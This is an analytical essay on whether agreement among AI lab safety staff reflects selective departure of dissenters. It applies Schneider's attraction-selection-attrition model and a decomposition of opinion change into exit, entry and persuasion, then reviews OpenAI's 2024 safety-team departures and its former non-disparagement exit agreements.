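# Do AI lab safety staff agree with their employers because the dissenters left?

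## Schneider's model and the question it raises about safety staff

Companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ people to make those systems less dangerous. An outsider, such as a journalist or a legislator, hears that the safety staff at one of these companies support its strategy, and wants to know how much weight to give their support. The staff have expertise and see things inside the company that the public does not, so if each of them had examined the strategy with an open mind and found it sound, their agreement would be good evidence for it. But they are not a random sample of experts. They chose to apply, the company chose to hire them, and so far they have chosen to stay. If the people who thought the strategy was a mistake never applied, or have since left, the outsider would hear much the same agreement whether the strategy was good or bad.

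The American organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider developed the attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) model in the early 1980s. Its central claim is that an organisation's members become more alike over time because of who applies, who gets hired and who leaves. Schneider had ordinary employers in mind, such as banks and retailers, and AI companies differ from these in ways that affect how well the model applies to them.

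Frontier labs are companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. Some research how to make models behave as intended, some test models for dangerous abilities, and others work on company policy or government relations. "Lab strategy" here means a company's plan to build frontier AI itself while trying to make it safe, including its decisions about pace, release and safety rules. The usual argument for such a plan is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful developers to be among the leaders. Critics reply that each additional leader speeds up the race. A person can therefore oppose lab strategy because they are very afraid of AI.

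### How the ASA model works

The theory came out of an argument among psychologists over whether behaviour depends mainly on character or on the situation. Much of the evidence for the power of situations came from laboratory experiments in which people were randomly assigned to conditions. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, objected that in working life people select themselves into settings that suit them and out of settings that do not, so each setting ends up with relatively similar people. The objection also applies to AI labs, since safety researchers were not randomly assigned to OpenAI or Anthropic.

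The best-known statement of the theory is Schneider's 1987 article "The People Make the Place", which grew out of his presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. He argued that an organisation is the way it is chiefly because of the people in it, while earlier writers had put more weight on technology, formal structure or the outside environment. In *People Management in Work Organizations*, Schneider (2020) says the merger of Chrysler and Mercedes failed because the two companies had different kinds of people. He offers this illustration without data, but it shows how much he thinks the mix of people can explain.

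The cycle begins with a founder, who sets up an organisation to pursue certain goals and brings in early colleagues and ways of working that suit those goals. Later members react to what the founder has made. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI, and safety was part of the company's stated purpose from the start, so a safety researcher who applied there already knew something about the company.

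Attraction is the stage at which people decide whether to apply to an organisation or accept its offer. Schneider relied on an old finding in social psychology, that people like those who resemble them. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, describes a set of experiments behind this finding, in which participants learned about the attitudes of a fictitious stranger. Their liking for the stranger rose linearly with the proportion of attitudes they shared. Schneider supposed that job seekers are similarly drawn to employers whose people seem like them.

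In the next stage, selection, the organisation chooses whom to hire. Interviewers may prefer candidates who resemble them, but hiring routines also limit the range of people who get through, even when every interviewer is fair. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) point out in *Do People Make the Place?* that employers return to the same universities year after year and apply the same tests with the same minimum scores.

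Attrition covers all departures, including resignations and dismissals. Schneider argues that people who fit an organisation badly are more likely to leave. He noted in 1982 that most turnover happens early in a person's time at an organisation, so an outsider who meets only the established staff has missed much of the sorting. If supporters and critics of a strategy leave at the same rate, the balance of opinion among those who remain stays roughly the same. The balance shifts when critics leave at a higher rate than supporters, which can be called "selective exit". An observer who then takes the remaining staff as typical of everyone who ever worked there is making the mistake known as survivorship bias.

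The cycle then repeats, as the people who stayed shape the next applicants' impression of the organisation and interview them. Schneider, Goldstein and Smith, in a 1995 update of the theory, called the expected result the homogeneity hypothesis. Homogeneity is how alike an organisation's members are on some trait, and researchers usually measure it by the trait's variance, with a smaller variance meaning a more homogeneous group. Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, stresses that the prediction applies within a single organisation. Two labs could each become more uniform while growing less like each other, so staff could largely agree within OpenAI and within Anthropic even if the two staffs seriously disagreed with each other.

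Schneider thought the process was dangerous. As Bretz and colleagues summarise his argument, a homogeneous organisation becomes less able to respond to outside threats and opportunities, then stagnates, and eventually declines and dies unless somebody counteracts the forces that made its people alike. However, *Do the People Make the Place?* (Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), a review of forty years of research on the model, reports several studies in which homogeneity was associated with better performance. Schneider's warning is still particularly relevant to safety staff, because part of their job is to notice when a plan has stopped being a good one, and a team whose members all came because they believed in the plan may be slow to notice.

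### From personality to beliefs about strategy

Schneider built his model mainly around lasting psychological characteristics. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe personality and interests as central to his work, while Billsberry puts shared values first. In the 1995 update, Schneider, Goldstein and Smith wrote that they expected the same predictions to hold for demographic differences. Applying Schneider's model to employees' views on whether a company should release an AI model this year, or build such models at all, extends it to another kind of characteristic.

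Extending the model to beliefs about strategy is a fairly modest step. Denton reads Schneider as making a claim about values, beliefs and attitudes as well as personality, and Billsberry also includes attitudes. A belief about strategy could plausibly affect how well someone fits in. Denton suggests that the process may not affect traits that have no bearing on fitting in or performing well. An opinion about the pace of AI development might be such a trait for an accountant at an AI lab, but for a safety researcher it concerns the purpose of the job.

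A more serious difficulty is that beliefs change more easily than personalities do. Schneider's 1982 report cites research with a vocational questionnaire that found people's interests remarkably stable over thirty years or more. So when a firm's employees have similar interests, it is reasonable to suspect that they arrived with them. We can't infer the same from similar opinions about strategy, because a researcher can arrive as a sceptic, hear the lab's reasons, see its internal evidence, and become a supporter within a few months. This is persuasion, which here means any change in a person's own beliefs after joining, whether caused by evidence, argument or social pressure.

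Schneider argued against a rival explanation, which Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer had proposed in the 1970s. They suggested that employees adapt their attitudes to the people around them and to their own past behaviour. On that account, people come to think well of a job partly because they have been in it for years. Earlier research had indeed found that long-serving employees have more positive attitudes to their work. Schneider replied that self-selection would produce the same finding, because discontented employees would have left before researchers could question them.

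The reply shows only that self-selection could explain the finding. A survey taken on a single day would look the same under both accounts. Schneider's own report contains evidence that both processes operate. It cites a ten-year study by Jeylan Mortimer and Jon Lorence, which found that people choose work that suits their values and that rewarding experience at work then strengthens those values. The research on similarity and liking also includes a case in which people became similar to those around them after they arrived, without anyone needing to leave. Billsberry mentions a study at an American women's college with a liberal tradition, where many students from conservative families took up liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance.

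Schneider also concluded that if an organisation's members are already alike, a researcher who studies only that organisation will see very little variation and may wrongly decide that differences between people do not matter there. He recommended following people over long periods and in several organisations. A poll of one lab's current safety staff could therefore be accurate and still not show an outsider how they came to agree.

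### Three beliefs inside "agreement"

The word "agreement" can also refer to at least three beliefs: that the risk from advanced AI is high, that the lab's strategy is the best one available, and that working at the lab is the right choice for oneself. These beliefs often go together, and a lab employee who says "I support what we're doing" may mean any of them.

Ruth, an invented researcher, tests new models for dangerous abilities. She thinks there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, which she considers appallingly high. She also thinks her lab is making matters worse, because releasing powerful models on a tight schedule pushes its competitors to hurry. She would much prefer the leading companies to slow down together under government supervision. So she holds the belief about risk but rejects the belief about strategy. She stays because she expects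 that if she resigned, the lab would carry on at the same speed and replace her with someone less worried.

Suppose a survey asks Ruth whether she supports the company's safety work. She can honestly say yes, because she thinks the danger is real and her own testing is useful. An outsider would be wrong to read her answer as an endorsement of the lab's strategy. Her resignation would be just as easy to misread. She might leave because a university offered her a better way to do the same research, even though her opinion of the strategy hadn't changed in years.

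The three beliefs also differ in how much an outsider can learn from hearing that staff share them. Concern about risk probably comes with the occupation, since people who think AI is harmless have little reason to make a career of AI safety. Jackson and Chung warn of a related confusion in workplace studies, where a researcher who measures only personality may attribute to personality an effect of occupation. Similarly, a lab's safety staff may share their fear of AI with safety researchers everywhere, in which case an outsider learns little about the lab from it. Almost all staff who have not left believe they are right to work there, although pay, a visa or loyalty to colleagues will keep some who doubt it. The outsider most wants to know what staff believe about strategy, and Ruth's case shows that neither concern about risk nor continued employment is a safe guide to that belief.

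Four explanations for why safety staff seem to agree with their lab's strategy are worth testing, and more than one may be true of the same team. The first is that the dissenters left, an idea that drew wide attention after a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024. The second is that people who rejected the strategy never joined, because they did not apply, did not receive an offer or turned it down. The third is that staff joined with mixed opinions, and evidence, argument or social pressure later persuaded them. The fourth is that staff agree less than they appear to, because some who disagree have stayed and say little about it in public.

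## How exit, hiring and persuasion each change a team's average view

Suppose half of a lab's safety staff support its strategy one year, and four-fifths support it two years later. Supporters may have won over sceptics, sceptics may have resigned, or the company may have hired many people who already agreed. You can't tell which happened from the two percentages alone. If you also know what the people who stayed, left and joined thought, you can divide the change exactly into the parts due to people changing their minds, leaving and joining.

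Economists face the same problem when they study productivity. If an industry's average productivity rises, existing firms may have improved, weak firms may have closed, or better ones may have opened. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) divides such a change among surviving, exiting and entering firms. The method applies to people with little change, except that it gives large firms more weight than small ones, whereas a count of opinions can give each person the same weight.

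### Dividing the change into three terms

Between dates 0 and 1, some people leave a team and others join. Stayers belong to it at both dates, leavers only at date 0, and entrants only at date 1. M is the average view of the whole team, and S, L and E are the averages among stayers, leavers and entrants. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone supports the strategy, each average is the share who say yes. *l* is the share of the date-0 team that left, and *e* is the share of the date-1 team that is new.

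At date 0 the team consists of stayers and leavers, so its average is

M₀ = (1 − *l*)S₀ + *l*L₀

which rearranges to S₀ − M₀ = *l*(S₀ − L₀). This is how far the average moves when the leavers drop out and nothing else changes. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), which studies firms in Indonesia, uses the same relation between surviving and exiting firms. At date 1 the team consists of stayers and entrants, so

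M₁ = (1 − *e*)S₁ + *e*E₁

and M₁ − S₁ = *e*(E₁ − S₁). Between the two dates the stayers' own average moves from S₀ to S₁. Adding the three movements together gives

M₁ − M₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + *l*(S₀ − L₀) + *e*(E₁ − S₁)

The persuasion term, S₁ − S₀, measures the change in the stayers' average view. The exit term, *l*(S₀ − L₀), depends on the share of the team that left and on how much the leavers' average view differed from the stayers'. If the two averages were the same, the exit term is zero, even if half the team left. The entry term, *e*(E₁ − S₁), compares the average view of new arrivals with that of the colleagues they joined. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any team, whatever people's reasons for staying, leaving or changing their minds.

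Measuring how exit changes a team's average view requires deciding what counts as leaving. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026), a study of Chinese state-owned firms between 1999 and 2008, counts a firm as leaving the state sector if it dropped out of the data or if it stayed in the data but no longer belonged to the state. Similarly, a safety researcher who moves to her company's product division has left the safety team, but she wouldn't appear on a list of resignations.

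### A worked example

Suppose that on a team of 30 people, 15 agree with their lab's strategy and 15 disagree. Over a year, 12 dissenters and 2 supporters leave, so 13 supporters and 3 dissenters remain. Agreement has risen from 50% to 81% without anyone changing their mind. The headcounts come from a report that OpenAI's safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16, but the opinions are invented.

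The persuasion term in the identity is zero because none of the 16 stayers changed their minds. The leavers made up 47% of the original team, and 14% of them agreed with the strategy, compared with 81% of the stayers. Multiplying the 67-point difference by 47% gives an exit term of about 31 points, which accounts for the entire rise in agreement.

For persuasion alone to produce the same result, all 30 people would have to stay and about 9 of the 15 dissenters would have to change their minds, bringing the number who agree to about 24. An outsider who saw agreement rise to 81% but did not know about the departures might well think the lab had persuaded most of its critics.

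Now suppose the lab fills the vacancies with 14 new people, 13 of whom agree. The team of 30 then has 26 supporters, or 87%. The entry term is only about 5 points, because the new people join colleagues who mostly agree already. Melitz and Polanec compare each group with the survivors at the same date. Comparing the new people with the original team, in which only half agreed, would attribute 20 points of the rise to hiring, even though the departures caused much of it. Melitz and Polanec argue that other decompositions mismeasure the effects of entry and exit, and they found a substantial error over five years of Slovenian manufacturing data.

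The exit term can overstate how much lower agreement would be if the leavers had stayed. Suppose the lab had hired 104 people after the 14 departures instead of 14, and 78 of them agreed. The team would have grown to 120, with 91 supporters, or 76%. The exit term would still be 31 points, and the entry term would be about −5. If nobody had left and the lab had made the same hires, 93 people out of 134 would have agreed, or 69%. On that comparison, the departures raised the final figure by only about 6 points. In a lab that grows this fast, the new hires' views soon affect the average much more than the leavers' views do.

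### Retention rates and odds

There is a shorter way to work out the effect of exit on its own. The odds of agreement are the number of supporters divided by the number of dissenters, so a team split 15 to 15 has odds of 1. When some people leave and nobody changes their mind,

new odds = old odds × (supporters' retention rate ÷ dissenters' retention rate)

In the example, 87% of supporters and 20% of dissenters stayed, a retention ratio of about 4.3. That raises the odds of agreement from 1:1 to 4.3:1, or 81% agreement.

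This formula does not include the total number of departures, so news that a safety team has lost half its members is not enough to show that its opinions have shifted. But a modest difference in retention compounds over time. If 95% of supporters and 80% of dissenters stay each year, the ratio is about 1.2 after one year and about 2 after four, by which point a group that began evenly divided is about two-thirds supporters.

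The effect of selective exit also depends on how many people agreed at the start. The ratio of 4.3 that takes a team from 50% agreement to 81% would take a team from 10% to about a third. Selective exit would make the members of that second team less alike, because it moves them closer to an even split. The variance of a yes-or-no view, which is the share who agree multiplied by the share who disagree, would rise from 0.09 to 0.22. Schneider's prediction of growing homogeneity therefore holds for a yes-or-no view only if enough members agree at the start, or if selective exit continues long enough to make them a large majority.

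Exit can have these effects even if no one on the team influences anyone else. *Forced Coincidence and Its Boundary in Finite Condition Structures* (Hirota, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which each member has certain conditions for staying. Each failed condition adds the same steady risk of leaving, so someone with two failed conditions leaves at twice the rate of someone with one. For example, one researcher might stay only while the lab funds her project, a second only while it publishes its safety tests, and a third only while it does both. If the lab stops doing just one of these things, the third researcher is as likely to leave as the colleague who required it. If it stops doing both, the third is twice as likely as either of the others to leave first. As members leave, those who remain are increasingly people with few unmet conditions.

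The same model shows why a cluster of resignations is hard to interpret. In one version, each affected person leaves separately, while in another, everyone who depended on a failed condition leaves at once. Any one person's chance of having left by a given date is the same in both. If five safety researchers resign in the same week, they may have encouraged one another to go, or they may have reacted independently to a single decision by the company.

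### When nobody knows what the leavers thought

Outsiders usually know roughly how many people left a team but much less about what they believed. They can still set limits on how many of the original members agreed with the strategy. Suppose 14 people leave a team of 30, and nobody knows their views. Of the 16 who stay, 13 agree with the strategy, and none of the 16 has changed their mind. The original level of agreement was then between 43% (13 of 30), if every leaver disagreed, and 90% (27 of 30), if every leaver agreed.

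The gap between the two limits always equals the share of the team that left, which here is 47 percentage points. If 5% of a team has left, the gap is only 5 points, and an outsider can ignore selective exit almost entirely. If half the team has left, the gap is 50 points, and an outsider needs to find out about the people who left before drawing any conclusion from those who stayed.

Even partial information about the leavers narrows these limits. If 6 of the 14 say they opposed the strategy at the first date, the upper limit falls from 90% to 70%. If 2 others say they supported it, the lower limit rises from 43% to 50%. The limits hold even if the people who speak up are not typical of all leavers, because they cover every possible split of opinion among those who stay silent. However, the people who speak up must report their earlier opinions accurately, and someone who became critical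 only after resigning may remember having been critical all along.

The limits also depend on no stayer having changed their mind. If up to 3 of the 13 supporters began as dissenters, the lower limit falls from 43% to 33%. If any number of stayers could have changed their minds in either direction, their present views put no limit on what the original team believed. An outsider needs some evidence about persuasion to infer past opinion from present opinion.

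### What a consensus is worth after selective exit

The arithmetic so far describes how agreement changes. An outsider mainly wants to know whether the strategy is good, and selective exit can make agreement much weaker evidence of that.

Suppose 60% of the original staff would back the lab's strategy if it were sound, and 30% would back it if it were unsound. Their opinions are fallible but informative, because each person is twice as likely to agree with a sound strategy as with an unsound one. Now suppose supporters stay at 20 times the rate of dissenters, as would happen if every supporter stayed and only one dissenter in 20 did. This multiplies the odds of agreement by 20, so agreement among the remaining staff rises from 60% to 97% if the strategy is sound, and from 30% to 90% if it is unsound. An outsider would hear near-unanimous support in either case.

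A ratio of 20 is extreme, so the table also includes the ratio of 4.3 from the team of 30 and a team whose supporters and dissenters leave at the same rate.

| Supporters' retention ÷ dissenters' retention | Agreement if the strategy is sound | Agreement if it is unsound | How many times likelier agreement is under a sound strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| 4.3 | 87% | 65% | 1.3 |
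| 20 | 97% | 90% | 1.1 |

An outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that the strategy is sound should raise that to 67% after hearing one randomly chosen employee endorse it, if departures have not been selective. With a retention ratio of 4.3, the chance rises only to 57%, and with a ratio of 20, only to 52%. At a ratio of 20, ten endorsements are worth roughly as much as one from the original team, even if all ten people formed their opinions independently, which colleagues rarely do.

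Dissent from an employee who has stayed deserves more attention than dissent in the original team. In the original team, a randomly chosen employee is 1.75 times as likely to dissent if the strategy is unsound as if it is sound. After selective exit at a ratio of 20, a randomly chosen remaining employee is about 3.2 times as likely. In this example, the few remaining critics' criticism is stronger evidence for an outsider than their colleagues' approval, even though the critics may look like eccentrics.

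An outsider who counts departures can recover some of the information that a poll of the remaining staff misses. If every supporter stays but only 5% of dissenters do, a team of 30 loses about 11 people under a sound strategy and about 20 under an unsound one. Real departures are harder to interpret because people also leave for better pay, a new city or a company of their own. The calculation also assumes that each group's retention rate is the same whether the strategy is sound or unsound, which an outsider can't take for granted.

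### How persuasion and exit affect each other

The three terms in the identity always add up to the total change, but the processes behind them are not independent. For example, a dissenter who changes her mind may stay when she would otherwise have resigned, and a disillusioned supporter may resign before anyone asks his view again.

In the earlier example, 12 dissenters and 2 supporters left a team of 30. If the lab instead persuades 6 of those dissenters and they stay, the team has 22 people, 19 of whom (86%) agree. By the identity, persuasion accounts for 27 points of the rise and exit for 9. Without persuasion, though, agreement would still have reached 81%, because those 6 people would have left. Persuasion therefore keeps 6 more people on the team but raises the percentage an outsider sees by only 5 points.

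A lab can also keep dissenters without changing their minds. In Hirota's model, an organisation may restore a failed condition before the person who depends on it leaves. For example, a researcher who was about to resign over her budget might stay once the lab restores it, but still disagree with the lab's strategy.

Disillusionment is a more serious problem for measuring persuasion. Suppose that in another invented team of 30, also evenly divided, a year at the lab turns 6 dissenters into supporters and 6 supporters into dissenters. The split is still even, but then the 6 new dissenters resign. Of the 24 people who remain, 15 agree, or 63%.

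A researcher who surveyed the team only at the beginning and end of that year would be misled. Among the stayers, agreement rose from 9 out of 24 to 15 out of 24, so the persuasion term is 25 points, and every change of mind the researcher observed favours the lab. The leavers all supported the strategy when first surveyed, so the exit term is −12.5 points, as if the lab had been losing its supporters. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but together they would suggest that inside information makes people think better of the strategy, when in this team it was as likely to make them think worse of it.

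The people who turned against the strategy left before the next survey, so it didn't record their change of mind. To record it, the researcher would have had to survey them again when they left. A shorter gap between surveys would also help, because it gives people less time to change their minds and leave.

The entry term has a similar problem because it uses new staff's views at the second survey, when some may have worked at the lab for a year or more. Someone who arrived sceptical and later came to agree looks the same as someone who agreed from the start. Only a survey taken near their first day would separate whom the lab hired from how their views changed afterwards. Anyone who joined after the first survey and left before the second appears in neither. Since most turnover comes early, as Schneider noted, two surveys some years apart could miss many of the people who fitted worst.

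### Simulating all three processes together

In 1991, organisation researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a computer simulation that combined hiring, socialisation and turnover, which correspond to the entry, persuasion and exit terms. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they have adopted the culture that management wants. The organisation hires people with various scores, socialisation changes those scores, and some employees leave, with all three processes running at the same time.

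Harrison and Carroll apply this kind of model to growing and declining organisations and to top management teams in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021, first published 2006). They argue that standard accounts of organisational culture concentrate on socialisation and give too little attention to entry, exit and growth. In their view, a company's culture can persist or change because of who joins and leaves, even when its training and social pressures stay the same.

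In an article for Stanford's business school, LaPlante (2006) also describes a version of the model for companies that merge. Its hiring component includes selectivity, meaning how carefully managers choose people who fit. Socialisation may come from colleagues, who pressure one another to adapt, or from management, through bonuses, training classes and retreats. The exit component includes what Harrison and Carroll call alienation, the extent to which people who don't fit in leave voluntarily. Colleagues or managers may ignore such people, or assign them unpleasant work, until they resign.

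Selective hiring, socialisation by management and alienation had the strongest effects on whether the two cultures came together after a merger. LaPlante reports that Carroll warned managers to treat the alienation result with caution because it depends on specific assumptions in a theoretical model. A merger also starts with two established cultures, which a lab's safety team usually doesn't have. Even so, the results give an outsider some reason not to assume that exit, hiring or persuasion is the main cause of agreement.

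In a much smaller model, exit, hiring and persuasion can each produce the same change in a team's average view. The table describes three invented teams of constant size, all starting with 50% agreement.

| | Team A: selective exit | Team B: selective hiring | Team C: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters who leave each year | 10% | 25% | None |
| Dissenters who leave each year | 40% | 25% | None |
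| Replacements who agree | 50% | 80% | No replacements |
| Changes of mind each year | None | None | 20% of dissenters convert, 5% of supporters turn against the strategy |

In Team C, 95% of supporters keep their view each year and 20% of dissenters convert. If A is this year's share of supporters, next year's share is 0.95A + 0.2(1 − A), or 0.2 + 0.75A. The same formula applies to Teams A and B. In all three teams, support rises from 50% to 58% after one year, 63% after two and 73% after five, and slowly approaches 80%. Annual polls would therefore give identical results for the three teams, however many years they ran.

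An outsider could tell Team C from the others by looking at a staff list, because nobody joins or leaves it. The list wouldn't distinguish Team A from Team B after the first year, because both lose a quarter of their members. To tell those two apart, the outsider would need to know that only a fifth of Team A's first leavers agreed with the strategy, compared with half of Team B's, or that Team B's replacements agreed more often than Team A's.

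The views of people who leave have to be compared with the balance of opinion in the team they left. Once Team A reaches 80% agreement, equal numbers of supporters and dissenters leave in a year, because 10% of the supporters and 40% of the dissenters are each 8% of the team. That even split doesn't mean disagreement had nothing to do with their leaving, since dissenters are still leaving at four times the rate of supporters.

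### What each view predicts

These calculations assume that people report their opinions honestly. If some do not, agreement can appear to rise without any exit, hiring or persuasion. Suppose 9 of the 15 dissenters in the original team of 30 say, when asked, that they support the strategy. Reported agreement would be 80%, almost the same as after the 14 departures.

The line between changing one's mind and only appearing to agree can be unclear. Ellinas, Allan and Johansson (2017), in *Dynamics of organizational culture*, built a simulation partly from a survey of 49 people about risk management at a British insurance organisation. A simulated employee may accept a colleague's idea because it makes the employee's own beliefs more consistent, or may accept one that makes them less consistent because of pressure from peers or higher-ranking people. In the simulation, an organisation could appear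 increasingly coherent while the individuals in it held less coherent sets of beliefs.

An anonymous survey can reveal hidden disagreement, because someone who privately rejects their employer's strategy would probably give a different answer there than in public. But an employee who came to believe in the strategy through social pressure might give the same answer in both, so the survey can't show whether evidence or social pressure produced the agreement that remains.

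The four explanations for agreement among safety staff lead to different predictions about people who stay, leave or join, and about the answers staff give anonymously. The table treats each explanation separately, although more than one may apply to a real team.

| View | Stayers | Leavers | Entrants | Anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dissenters left | They already agreed at the first date and have changed little | They agreed less than the stayers did before they left | They need not agree more than the stayers | They match what staff say openly |
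| Agreement came before the first day of work | They agreed when they joined and have changed little | They agreed about as much as the stayers | They agree on arrival, and more than similar researchers who did not join | They match what staff say openly |
| Staff came to agree after joining | The same people agree more at the second date than at the first | They agreed about as much as the stayers at the first date, though some may have turned against the strategy before leaving | They have mixed views on arrival and agree more after some time at the lab | They match what staff say openly |
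| Staff agree less than they appear to | They sound supportive, but many have private doubts | Some express disagreement after leaving that they had kept quiet about | They have mixed private views but soon learn to sound supportive | They show less agreement than staff express openly |

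## The view that dissenters left: OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

If safety staff agree with their employers because the dissenters left, then the people who left must already have agreed with their lab's strategy less than their colleagues did. OpenAI is the best-known test case. Between February and November 2024, it lost most of the people who had led its work on the dangers of future AI systems, and several of them criticised the company as they left.

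Much of that work belonged to a team called Superalignment, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it could not rely on him to be candid. He returned within days, after most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

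### The departures of 2024

William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher, resigned on 15 February 2024. He announced it online and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. In April OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit the same month. He said he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

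Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. Leike at first said only that he had resigned. A few days later he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had existed for less than a year. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company had helped pioneer the testing of AI systems for catastrophic risks and would delay releasing a system that did not yet meet its safety bar.

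Another co-founder, John Schulman, led alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) until he too left in August for the rival lab Anthropic. That month, Goldman (2024) named seven other researchers who had left in *Exodus at OpenAI*: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo told her that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained.

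This figure, the one people cite most often, is one former employee's count. Kokotajlo had left four months earlier and still had friends at the company, so he was in a good position to know. But he was a critic of OpenAI, and "AGI safety" has no fixed definition. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record but didn't offer a different number.

The departures continued in the autumn. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October after more than six years. OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team and moved its work to other departments. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance and forecasting, resigned in November, as did Lilian Weng, who led the safety systems group, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage.

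### The reasons people gave

| Who | Left in 2024 | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February | None at first; by August, loss of trust in OpenAI to develop AI responsibly | None given, later distrust of leadership |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April | OpenAI dismissed him; he connects this with a memo he sent to the board about weak security, and OpenAI denies the connection | Dismissal |
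| Pavel Izmailov | April | OpenAI dismissed him, reportedly for leaking | Dismissal |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly | Distrust of leadership |
| Cullen O'Keefe (policy and law) | Spring | A post as research director at the Institute for Law & AI | Other work |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | A personally meaningful project | Other work |
| Jan Leike | May | Long disagreement over the company's priorities | Disagreement over strategy |
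| John Schulman | August | A wish to do hands-on alignment research; he said OpenAI's leaders had supported such research | Other work |
| The seven researchers Goldman names | By August | None in Goldman's report | None given |
| Miles Brundage | October | Freedom to publish, independence and time for industry-wide questions | Other work, with some disagreement over limits on publishing |
| Richard Ngo | November | Events of the past year had made it harder to trust that his work would do good; he also wanted to do independent research | Distrust of leadership and other work |
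| Lilian Weng | November | A wish for something new after seven years | Other work |
| Rosie Campbell | November | Unease about changes at the company and the loss of colleagues who had shaped its culture | Disagreement over the company's direction |

Six of these 19 people said they left at least partly because of disagreement or distrust, and four said only that they wanted to do other work. No reason is known for another seven. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he told Goldman that he couldn't speak to the reasoning behind every resignation.

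Employees can also distrust a company's leaders without disagreeing with its strategy. One former employee, discussing these resignations online, wrote that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in leaving and that bad safety policies had not. Someone might think it right for a careful company to build AGI first, and resign because OpenAI was not being careful. Kokotajlo seems to have been close to this position. He told Goldman that OpenAI had in some sense betrayed the plan "we had as of 2022", under which companies would test for long-term risks, make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and use the results as a template for regulation. By his account, OpenAI had changed more than he had, so a survey in 2022 might have recorded him as a supporter of the company's strategy. A researcher comparing opinions in 2022 and 2024 would then have seen a supporter leave.

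The departures themselves may be better evidence than the leavers' statements. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described OpenAI as arguably the best place in the world to do safety research, since it had the most advanced systems to study and immense resources. He argued that people who sincerely believed AI was dangerous would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to the work. He rejected the possibility that Sutskever and Leike left simply because their division was no longer needed, since both could have moved to prestigious, well-paid work on making AI more capable.

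Salib's argument is strongest for Leike, who said much the same himself. It is weaker for the others because it depends on the people who left having nowhere better to go. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and Sutskever soon founded his own company, so neither had to give up research on advanced AI. Salib also counts O'Keefe among the departures that should cause alarm, although O'Keefe had left for a senior research post elsewhere.

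### OpenAI's exit agreements

An outsider can infer very little from the silence of employees who left up to May 2024, because OpenAI had made criticism expensive. Much of its employees' pay came as units that gave them a share in the company's profits, and for many these were worth more than their salary. Under the paperwork they signed on joining, they would lose the units, including those they had already earned, unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving.

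A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue. Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* on 17 May 2024 that the one OpenAI gave departing staff also forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public information, or to mention that the agreement existed. Staff who signed still had reason to be careful, because OpenAI controlled access to the only events at which former staff could sell their units. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose units that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

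Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed by it. Within about a week, the company told former employees that it was removing the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also released people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. They still had to protect confidential information.

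The agreements probably make the record understate disagreement. Before late May 2024, departing employees who disagreed with OpenAI had a strong financial reason to say nothing or to talk about their next job. In March, a tally of stated reasons would have listed Saunders as giving none, but in August he and Kokotajlo wrote publicly that they had resigned because they had lost trust in the company. Some of the others who left silently may have felt the same way.

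The agreements cannot explain everything, because Schulman, Brundage, Ngo, Weng and Campbell all left after OpenAI had dropped the ban. Their reasons still varied. Campbell was the most critical, while Schulman and Weng were not critical at all, and Schulman volunteered that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research. People may also stay polite because they hold units or expect to work with former colleagues again. Press coverage adds a different bias, since reporters are more likely to cover a resignation in protest than a quiet move to a university.

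### Evaporative cooling

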